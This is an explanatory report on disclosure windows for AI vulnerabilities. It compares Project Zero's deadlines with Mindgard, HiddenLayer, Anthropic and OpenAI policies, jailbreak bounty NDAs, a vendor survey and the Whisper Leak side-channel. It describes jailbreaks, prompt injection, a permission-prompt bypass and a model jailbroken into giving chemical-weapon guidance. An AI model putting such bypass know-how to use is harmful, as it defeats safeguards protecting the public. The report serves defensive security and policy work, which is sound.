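# Disclosure timelines for AI vulnerabilities when the fix needs retraining

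## The 90-day window and what counts as fixing an AI system

In coordinated disclosure, the usual way to disclose a security flaw, the finder reports it privately to the vendor and publishes the details later, on terms the two have agreed or the finder has announced. The time between the report and publication is the disclosure window. For more than a decade, many researchers have set it at 90 days.

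The 90-day window comes from ordinary software, where a programmer can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and ship a patch. Flaws in AI systems can't always be fixed this way. A chatbot vendor may be able to block a reported attack within days by adding a filter, but need to retrain the model or redesign the product to remove the underlying weakness. Some weaknesses have no known fix. In such cases, it is unclear what the 90 days are for and who should bear the risk during that time.

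A case usually starts when a reporter, who may be an academic, a hobbyist or a company's research team, sends the vendor a description and demonstration of the flaw. The vendor reproduces the problem, writes a fix and tests it. If the vendor does not answer, or if the same flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can step in and pass information between the parties. Once a fix is out, the flaw normally gets a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to it, and the reporter publishes the details. Users then have to install the update, and until they do, attackers can use the published details to attack them.

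According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on systems for reporting AI flaws, this arrangement developed over three decades. It depends on the flaw staying secret. Once someone else finds the same flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery, each further day without disclosure may help an attacker more than the vendor.

### Project Zero's deadline

The 90-day figure probably owes most of its standing to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. When Google (2015) extended the team's deadline to all its researchers, it called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice. At the time, CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, 120. The number was a compromise between existing customs rather than an estimate of how long a particular kind of repair takes.

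Project Zero made its deadline firm because letting vendors decide when details could be published had worked poorly. Its researchers had done that for over a decade before the team existed. (The team uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for this arrangement, though the term commonly has a broader meaning.) Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Meanwhile, the researchers saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same flaws. After the team introduced the deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

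Vendors have mostly met the 90-day deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 reports under that deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors fixed 95.5% in time. The share is 96.9% for reports since February 2015, when vendors could first ask for a short extension. That includes fixes made during the extension. Of the 1,927 reports in that period, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the following two weeks. The 3 November 2026 version of Project Zero's public tracker lists 57 closed reports from that year, with fix times from 0 to 101 days. Half took 42 days or less, and 19 took under 30. Six other reports had passed the deadline unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. All these figures are for conventional software, such as image decoders and operating-system kernels.

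From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a policy it called "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. The extra 30 days gave users time to install the update. A vendor that could not finish by day 90 but committed to a patch by day 104 could ask for a 14-day grace period, and the team then published on day 120. If the team had evidence that attackers were already using a flaw against real users, the deadline was seven days and the grace period three. If a vendor missed its deadline without an extension, the team published at once, with rare exceptions such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

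The team added the adoption period as a concession to vendors. In a 2020 trial, it had published on day 90 whatever the vendor did, hoping that vendors would patch early to give their users more time. Willis (2021), of Project Zero, reported that patching times barely changed and that vendors kept objecting to publication before most users had updated. He expected to tighten the scheme to 84+28 days in 2022, but that did not happen.

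In July 2025 Willis added a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of sending a report, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The notice is mainly for downstream companies, which build a supplier's component into their own products and may be slow to adopt the supplier's fix.

Then, on 13 November 2026, the team dropped most of these allowances. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to large language models, which help attackers find flaws faster and make rediscovery more likely. They also make it quicker to work out a flaw from its patch, so withholding details for a month after the patch protects few people and may give users a false sense of secrecy. The team now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they are fixed, with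 no grace period or adoption period. The window will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team still handles actively exploited flaws separately and faster. Vendors it consulted feared that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that engineers would prioritize Project Zero's reports over more severe ones from elsewhere.

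Other finders are also changing their disclosure timelines, though not all in the same direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, will cut the window for serious flaws it reports to other vendors from 90 days to 30 in January 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timeline open-ended by default. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic justifies the shorter window partly by arguing that models can now help write fixes. This is plausible for code, but it is much less obvious that models can speed up a fix that requires retraining a model and finding out what else has changed.

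### What there is to fix in an AI product

A chatbot or coding assistant is only partly code. It is built around a model whose behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers learned in training. The vendor usually starts each conversation with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions about its role and what to avoid. Separate, smaller models called safety classifiers screen requests or answers and block some of them. Ordinary software fetches documents, runs tools for the model and displays the output. Everything runs on servers with their own accounts and access rights.

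Any layer can contain a flaw, and a vendor can respond to a flaw in one layer by changing another, so the distinction between a mitigation and a root-cause fix is important. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a paper from CERT/CC and its parent institute, gives the usual definitions. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system. A mitigation, such as input filtering, reduces the impact but leaves the code in place. By that standard, a safety classifier placed in front of a weak model is a mitigation, however well it works.

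Measurements like those in Project Zero's tracker are scarce for layers other than code, so fix times for those layers can only be estimated roughly from the work a change involves.

| Layer | What a fix changes | Rough time, for a model on the vendor's own servers | Does it remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Configuration, access rights, an ordinary patch | Hours to days | Yes, if the flaw lies there |
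| Surrounding software | Code that fetches documents, runs tools or displays answers | Days to about three months; longer for a redesign | Yes for a coding error; for a model flaw it usually limits the damage |
| System prompt | Some sentences of instruction | Hours, plus testing | No |
| Safety classifiers | The threshold for blocking, or the classifier's own weights | Hours for a threshold; days to weeks for retraining | No, unless the flaw is in the classifier |
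| Weights | The model itself, through further training or a successor | Days to weeks for a short training run with tests; months for a new model | Sometimes, and seldom provably |

Flaws in servers and the software surrounding a model fit existing disclosure customs well. Spring and colleagues note that a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, gets a CVE identifier and a patch like any other. Changes to this software can also protect a model from an attack that the model itself cannot resist. One early CVE for a machine-learning flaw concerned an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. Attackers with enough examples and the scores the filter gave them could train a copy of the filter and practise on it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) records that the remedy limited the information available through the filter's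 interface. This made the filter harder to copy but could leave any weaknesses it had learned unchanged.

A system prompt is the easiest thing to change, but the weakest fix. The model processes it as text, much as it does the user's message, and training makes the model likely to follow it, but no mechanism forces it to. A vendor who adds a sentence forbidding some behaviour will normally see less of it, but a differently worded request may bring it back.

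Classifiers are stronger, partly because they sit outside the model. Anthropic tested one model, Claude Opus 5.5, with safeguards set for different kinds of customer, and the results show how separate classifiers are from the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results on ten challenges in planning and executing cyber operations, each attempted five times. With the safeguards for ordinary accounts, the system blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With the settings for approved defenders, it blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the settings for approved attack-testing teams, it blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test was about access rather than repairing a flaw, but it is relevant to repairs because a block at the first prompt does not show whether the model has lost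 the ability.

Fixing a model's own behaviour requires changing its weights, which differs from patching ordinary software. A programmer can usually find the line of code that causes a crash, but a flaw in a model arises from a great many weights that also produce everything else the model does. Engineers therefore retrain the model. They collect examples of the wanted behaviour, run further training, and test whether the flaw has gone and whether anything else has got worse. Cattell and colleagues add that a vendor may instead have to alter the model's architecture or redefine what the product is for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *Securing AI* that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix the problem only partly, at significant expense or with a loss of performance. It advises users and vendors to expect slower and less perfect fixes.

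Vendors sometimes repair a shipped product by retraining its model. Spring and colleagues cite a 2019 flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, which Apple said it had addressed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no further details, so outsiders cannot tell how much retraining the fix took or how completely it worked.

Where retraining is too slow or too uncertain, the remedy may be a change outside the model. Spring and colleagues discuss a printed T-shirt pattern that stops object detectors from recognising the wearer as a person. An operator could switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed shirt, or require everyone on the site to wear a uniform. Either might work well for a given building, but the detector would remain as easy to fool as before.

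Who holds the weights matters as much as how long it takes to change them. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, so a finished change reaches every user at once and a patch adoption period is almost unnecessary. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the vendor can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Some of the detectors in the T-shirt example had been available for download since 2016, four years before Spring and colleagues wrote.

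### Deciding that a model flaw has gone

Testing a fix for a conventional bug is fairly simple. The vendor runs the reporter's demonstration against the new version and checks that the program no longer crashes or leaks. Engineers can also read the changed code to see why the fix works. Neither step establishes much about whether a model has been fixed. Blocking the exact input in the report shows only that this input no longer works, and a reworded version may still get through. More generally, Cattell and colleagues explain that a model has no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. It produces outputs with certain probabilities, and a repair shifts them.

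A repair that stops only a percentage of attacks is an awkward kind of fix because an attacker can keep trying. If a fraction p of attempts still succeeds after the repair, an attacker who makes n independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A repair that stops 99% of attempts therefore leaves the attacker a 63% chance of getting through in a hundred attempts and a 95% chance in three hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because the vendor can suspend an account after a run of refusals and the attacker can learn from each refusal what to change.

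Testing has a similar limit. A vendor who makes n independent attack attempts, all of which fail, can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate, p, is below roughly 3/n. After fifty failures, p could still be almost 6%. Anthropic's fifty blocked trials support an even weaker general claim, because they came from only ten challenges. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack the vendor thought to try. Spring and colleagues judged in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses.

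It is also unclear what counts as a flaw. Everybody expects a spam filter to miss some messages. Cattell and colleagues observe that a report of one missed message is of little use, and that even thousands of misses may call for no more than the next scheduled retraining. But a simple recipe that reliably gets messages past the filter is a vulnerability. The same distinction applies to a chatbot that occasionally gives an answer it should have refused, but there is no agreed threshold for how reliably someone must be able to cause an error before it counts as a vulnerability.

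Outsiders have trouble checking whether and how a vendor has fixed a flaw. Users of a hosted model generally cannot see which version they are using, and once the vendor has changed it, nobody else can reproduce the original fault. A reporter who finds that the attack has stopped working may not know whether the vendor retrained the model, adjusted a classifier or added a line to the system prompt. This matters if the reporter has promised to publish once the flaw is fixed.

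Project Zero has had a similar problem with conventional software. Help Net Security reports that the team often went back and forth with a vendor several times before they agreed on whether a bug was fixed, especially when the code was not public. The team expects this judgement to get harder now that vendors have begun to try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. Under its new policy, the team will still track whether bugs are fixed, but a fix no longer affects the disclosure date. That approach is attractive for AI flaws because nobody has to decide what percentage counts as a fix, but it also means publishing details of flaws that may have no foreseeable fix.

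Whether that is acceptable depends on how much publication helps attackers, and Project Zero's older defence of firm deadlines does not apply well to AI models. The team argued that releasing a few unfixed bugs makes little difference in the short term, because a report typically describes one part of a longer chain of exploits, an attacker needs skill and time to build the rest, and a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. But a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, can be a complete attack as soon as someone reads it, and the repair may be months away. Project Zero also says that opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for disclosed flaws that need little further work, which would include working jailbreaks.

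On the other hand, CSET found that attacks on machine-learning systems tend to be brittle and had been less disruptive in practice than in the laboratory. But the obstacles it lists, such as varied lighting and redundant sensors, hinder attacks on systems that perceive the physical world and do little to protect a chatbot that anyone can type into.

### Publishing without notice

Machine-learning researchers long had no disclosure window. They tended to publish new attacks without warning the people who developed or used the algorithm, a custom Spring and colleagues called a "zero notification paradigm". Academic pressure to share results quickly was one cause, but there were also practical ones. An algorithm such as gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, has no vendor to notify, and no register lists which products use which algorithm. Many of the weaknesses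 had also been public for years.

CERT/CC had met this difficulty when it published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent misclassify inputs at will. The only known remedy was to add layers of protection around the model, and several of the centre's analysts doubted that a weakness with neither an owner nor a proper fix belonged in the CVE catalogue. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that the researchers' custom would conflict with the security profession's, but they declined to predict how the conflict would end.

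Giving notice has since become common, at least where the target is a commercial model with an identifiable vendor. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, describes a procedure close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. The researchers contacted the affected providers so they could reproduce and mitigate each failure. They published sanitised prompts and scoring rules, and kept the full transcripts for providers and peer reviewers. The study also notes that the major providers' public guidance separates problems of model behaviour from vulnerabilities in infrastructure or accounts. That distinction can determine whether a report gets a disclosure window at all. When a vendor told Project Zero that it would not fix a reported bug, the team's practice was to stop treating the report as a vulnerability and publish the details.

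## What disclosure policies say about slow fixes

Project Zero, Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI security companies Mindgard and HiddenLayer publish rules for handling flaws they find in other companies' products. Only Mindgard's rules mention retraining. Under the others, a vendor with a slow fix has to rely on an extension, an exception or the finder's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI also have rules for people who report flaws to them, and those rules give the vendor much more control over when the details come out.

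### Rules for reporting to other companies

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged, including filters on inputs and outputs, a stronger system prompt or a change in how the product retrieves documents. Mindgard judges these fixes by how robust they are, and may keep a case open if someone can get past a filter just by rewording a prompt. When a flaw can be fixed only by fine-tuning or retraining, Mindgard considers the time and computing involved if the vendor asks for an extension, as long as the vendor protects users with filters or similar measures in the meantime.

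This arrangement is reasonable because users get some protection early and the vendor gets time for the real repair. An extension generally lasts up to 30 days, and Mindgard may renew it if the vendor keeps making progress. But Mindgard's examples of progress are a patch ready for testing and a plan for rolling it out, and a vendor in the middle of a training run may not have either.

It is also unclear when the vendor would need its first extension, because the policy contains two dates. Mindgard sets a 90-day deadline in the introduction, but the public disclosure clause commits it to publishing 30 days after its first report, with guidance on reproducing the flaw. The clause on active exploitation also treats day 30 as the normal publication date. Mindgard may have meant the 30 days only for vendors that do not reply, whom the preceding clause discusses, but it does not say so. A vendor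 that expects to retrain a model should ask on the first day which date applies.

HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* sets a shorter window of 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension if, for example, the vendor is about to release a patch. The 60 days start when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or receives a written report of it, so any time it spends confirming the flaw before telling the vendor leaves the vendor less time to fix it. HiddenLayer gives itself more time than it gives vendors, since outsiders who find flaws in its own products must give it at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else.

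HiddenLayer has a rule for slow fixes, though it does not mention retraining. If a fix is not reasonably likely within the agreed time, the maintainer must publish an advisory listing possible mitigations. HiddenLayer may then share details of the flaw to help others defend themselves. This works well for software that customers run, because they can change a setting or disable a feature while they wait. Users of a hosted chatbot can do much less with an advisory, since only the vendor can add a filter or change the model. HiddenLayer does not explain what happens if the maintainer refuses to publish the advisory.

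Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) follows the 90-day custom more closely. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. A vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details so that users have time to install it.

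A vendor that needs to retrain a model would probably have to rely on a different provision, in which Anthropic reserves the right to adjust deadlines for findings that involve "exceptional remediation complexity". Anthropic says it will communicate the change and the reason as appropriate. The provision does not define exceptional complexity or limit the delay, so a vendor cannot know in advance how much time it will get.

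OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. When it announced the policy, OpenAI said it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take more collaboration and time to resolve. That argument was about code, but it applies at least as well to fixes that need retraining.

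OpenAI's policy sets no deadline, but OpenAI may publish without the vendor's consent if there is credible evidence of active exploitation, if the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence, if the two sides disagree materially about severity or patching, or if OpenAI considers disclosure essential to protect users or the public interest. A vendor that is steadily retraining a model could get all the time it needs, but only while OpenAI agrees that the wait is justified.

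### Rules for reporting to Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the bug bounty rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes, researchers may not reveal even the existence of a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* contains the same condition. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it does not commit to giving permission by any date, and there is no 90-day deadline after which researchers can publish without it. Researchers may still report similar flaws to other organisations.

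A slow fix can also cost researchers bounty money. Anthropic is working on a broad repair for flaws that bypass the permission prompt shown before Claude Code, its programming tool, runs a command. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic still accepts reports of such flaws, but warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if the planned repair will cover the flaw. It pays only for the first report of a flaw, so someone who finds a new bypass during this work may get nothing.

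In a November 2025 copy of its rules on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI tells researchers to keep details confidential until its security team authorises their release. It aims to do this within 90 days of receiving the report, but researchers gain no right to publish if it takes longer.

In its policy on assigning CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) asks reporters to keep quiet until "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place", and then works out a disclosure timeline with them. A good filter could therefore end the wait without any change to the weights, although OpenAI does not explain who decides whether a mitigation is sufficient. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers, so if it quietly repairs a hosted model, the public CVE catalogue will usually have no record of the flaw or of how long the repair took.

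Jailbreaks mostly fall outside these rules. OpenAI excludes them from its security bounty because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and directs people who report them to a feedback form. Anthropic also excludes them and provides an email address for reports. Neither company sets a timetable for these reports. A flaw that can't be fixed quickly needs a longer disclosure window, but the same difficulty can exclude it from the disclosure process.

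In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts outside reports of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI system reads take control of what it does (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, an attack must hijack a user's AI agent at least 50% of the time. This threshold is clear, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an injection that works one time in ten can still succeed often if an attacker tries it on many agents. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which again favours those that are easy to fix. Jailbreaks remain out of scope.

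### A worked example

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a hosted model on 1 March 2026. The vendor puts a filter in front of the model on 15 March and expects to release a retrained model on 1 August, 153 days after the report. Nobody is exploiting the flaw. When are the details published?

Much of this example is hypothetical. Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their rules for reporting flaws to others with software in mind, and none has promised to apply them to model flaws. Anthropic last updated its policy on 6 March, five days after the imagined report. The example also assumes that HiddenLayer reported the flaw on the day it found it.

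| Whose rules | If the filter counts as the fix | If only the retrained model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, 30-day clause | 31 March | 31 March, unless Mindgard grants extensions |
| Mindgard, 90-day deadline | 30 May | 30 May, or up to 28 August with three extensions |
| HiddenLayer | 30 April, or earlier if both sides agree | 30 April, or 30 May with an extension |
| Anthropic, reporting to others | 15 March for initial details, 29 April for full technical details | 30 May, or 13 June with an extension; full technical details perhaps 15 September |
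| OpenAI, reporting to others | No set date | No set date |
| Project Zero, under its rules at the time | 14 April | 30 May |
| Anthropic, receiving a security report | When it gives written confirmation | When it gives written confirmation |
| OpenAI, receiving a security report | Aims to authorise release by 30 May | Aims to authorise release by 30 May |

Under Anthropic's and Project Zero's rules, counting the filter as a fix brings publication forward. Project Zero would have published 30 days after the filter went live, 109 days before the retrained model is due. Anthropic would publish full technical details 94 days before the model is due. A vendor that says its filter has solved the problem could therefore have less time before publication than one that admits the filter is a stopgap.

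Every user has the filter on 15 March, so the further 30 or 45 days only delay when attackers can study the details and look for a way past it. Whether they find one depends on how good the filter is, and the policies that start a clock at the patch include no test of its quality.

Mindgard's policy handles this better because it makes an interim filter a condition for more time. But two 30-day extensions after day 90 would end on 29 July, three days before the retrained model is due, so the vendor would need a third. If the extensions instead started after day 30, under Mindgard's 30-day clause, the vendor would need five.

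If only the retrained model counts as a fix, none of the fixed periods is long enough. Under a 90-day deadline, publication comes 63 days before the new model, or 49 days before it with Anthropic's 14-day extension. Publication can wait until 1 August only at the discloser's discretion: Mindgard could grant repeated extensions, Anthropic could apply its exception for complex repairs, or OpenAI could agree to wait.

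Anthropic's date for full technical details is uncertain for another reason. Anthropic counts its 45-day delay from the release of a patch but does not say whether the delay still applies if the 90 days run out before there is one. If the delay does apply, Anthropic would publish some information on 30 May and the rest on 15 September, 45 days after the retrained model is released. If not, it could publish everything on 30 May.

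If the vulnerability were being actively exploited, Anthropic would instead aim for "a patch or mitigation" by 8 March, or by 15 March if it granted the extra week. The filter would just meet the extended target. Anthropic explicitly accepts a mitigation only for this deadline, which suggests that it would not normally treat a filter as a patch.

### Secrecy that outlasts the fix

If the flaw in the example were a jailbreak and the researcher had reported it through one of the labs' private bounties, they might never be allowed to publish it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Participants try to get past Anthropic's classifiers to obtain answers to a set of harmful biological questions. They must first sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars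 them from revealing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

OpenAI has similar terms. The NDA for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and kept the NDA requirement.

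Vendors have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret before it is fixed, since a universal jailbreak for biological questions could be useful to anyone who read it. There can also be reasons for secrecy after the fix. If the vendor has only retrained a classifier, the old jailbreak gives attackers a starting point for a new one. The same technique may also work on another company's model. And some of what participants learn, such as the test questions and the model's answers, may be dangerous whether or not the jailbreak still works.

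Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, accept that early publication is dangerous but argue that these NDAs go much further than necessary. They write from the reporter's side, since Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, and Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks. They object that the agreements prevent researchers from warning governments and do not clearly allow them to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. The public and policymakers also cannot see how many serious jailbreaks there are or how quickly companies respond. The companies grade the severity of the reports themselves and have a reason to understate it.

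The proposed NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a reasonable disclosure period had passed, and could notify governments and other affected developers. This seems mostly right. The danger of publishing a working prompt is no reason to withhold it from another developer that needs to defend against it, and a general description may give attackers little they can use. But some jailbreaks are so simple that a general description gives away the method, so someone would still have to decide how much detail is safe.

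The argument is less convincing on how quickly companies can fix jailbreaks. Google has said it leaves them out of its disclosure programmes because fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. However, they also cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Companies may well be able to block a reported jailbreak quickly, but this result suggests that many others remain. It also weakens the case for permanent secrecy, because attackers who can build jailbreaks from public techniques gain less from reading about one more.

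Researchers who refuse to sign have few good alternatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

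With ordinary software, a reporter can respond to a vendor's silence by publishing. HiddenLayer does so after 45 days if the vendor has not acknowledged its report, and Mindgard moves towards publication after at least three attempts at contact over 30 days or more. This puts pressure on the vendor, but publishing a working method for getting chemical-weapons instructions from a model could do far more harm than the vendor's silence. In such a case the reporter cannot credibly threaten to publish, so the vendor can ignore the report.

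Anthropic launched a separate HackerOne programme, on more open terms, for jailbreaks that unlock hacking assistance from its Claude Fable 5 model, and published a proposed severity scale at the same time. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. The programme does not pay, so researchers have to choose between a reward and the freedom to publish.

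British government advice supports bounty programmes but doesn't settle how open they should be. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents a joint project with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that examined how far disclosure practices from cybersecurity could help with AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both organisations welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. They recommended a clear scope, an internal review to deal with known weaknesses before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce.

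The two agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers need mature security management and disclosure processes first, or they may mishandle the reports they receive. None of the principles that Infosecurity Magazine lists includes a time limit. The agencies instead called for research into how developers should mitigate the weaknesses people find, how to judge their severity, and how public the programmes should be.

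### How 264 vendors treat AI flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually detailed rules, and many AI companies have none. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 vendors from the market-research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites list security contacts, and found 168 policies or contact notices. They examined the text about AI in the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

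Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Another 40% offered bounties, and about 16% accepted reports without paying. Most of the rest gave only a contact address. Model providers did better than the other vendors. Only 8% of them had no channel, but only 48% explicitly mentioned AI flaws or included AI products in their scope.

Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that resembled ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, and jailbreaking in only 3 of 11. The samples are small, and Piao and colleagues counted only explicit mentions, but the difference fits how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their own programmes.

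Eight vendors justified excluding flaws by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the behaviour was expected, and only two said that they could not patch the problem. Google, for example, argued that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". Piao and colleagues conclude that some vendors are selling products they acknowledge they can never fix, at least directly. They also consider a more hopeful view, in which vendors gradually improve the defences around models that remain insecure.

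The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it does not include OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty or the Fable 5 programme. Vendors may also fix AI flaws even when their policies do not mention AI. The coding-tool company Cursor, for example, has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also did not measure how long vendors took to fix the flaws they accepted.

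Their figures suggest that vendors have given more thought to accepting AI reports than to what happens afterwards. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure, barely more than the 50% among the rest. Under the 44% without one, a researcher whose report leads to months of retraining may find no guidance on when or whether they can publish.

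## A fast fix for chatbots that leaked topics through encrypted traffic

Vendors can address some flaws in AI products without months of retraining. In 2025, Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or demonstrated Whisper Leak, an attack in which someone watching a person's encrypted connection to a chatbot could often tell whether the person was asking about a particular topic. Four vendors deployed a mitigation within about five months, and their users did not have to install anything.

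### Why streaming gives a topic away

A chatbot writes its answer in tokens, short pieces of text usually one to seven characters long. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, hides the text but not its length. Each encrypted message is as long as the original plus a roughly constant overhead. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that the overhead on DeepSeek's chatbot was 102 bytes, so a 107-byte packet contained a five-character token. The gaps between packets also reveal information, because a model produces some passages faster than others.

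An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record all this without breaking the encryption. Answers to similar questions tend to resemble each other, so a classifier trained on enough recordings can learn to recognize a given topic.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *What Was Your Prompt?* that token lengths can reveal the content of encrypted chatbot responses. They trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into text, and accurately reconstructed 29% of the assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 55%. OpenAI and Microsoft were among the affected vendors.

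The simplest remedy is random padding. The vendor adds a random number of meaningless characters to each message before encrypting it, and the user's software ignores them. A five-character token might then be sent as nine characters in one answer and 20 in the next. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) describes how the internet company Cloudflare responded after the 2024 researchers contacted it. Cloudflare immediately padded the output of Workers AI, its service for running models, and then automatically protected everyone using its AI Gateway, which also covers models that customers run elsewhere.

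Other vendors did less. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI padded its web chatbot but not its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The API sent several tokens in each packet, which was enough to defeat the 2024 technique.

### Testing 28 models

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could still recover the topic without knowing the length of each token. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version to each chatbot 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They also inserted extra spaces at random in the questions to keep the vendor from reusing stored answers, which would have distorted the timing.

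The researchers recorded packet sizes and timings and trained three kinds of classifier on them. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in wordings that were not in the training data.

McDonald and Bar Or's main measure combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% in this test. They write that classifiers scored above 98% on traffic from 17 of the 28 models, but their detailed results list 13 models at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. Classifiers scored between 82% and 84% on Google's three Gemini models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. Sending tokens in groups was not a reliable defence. Alibaba's two models sent an average of 4.4 tokens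 at a time, and the classifiers still reached 99%.

A real eavesdropper would face far more irrelevant traffic, so the researchers also projected the results if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that a classifier could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

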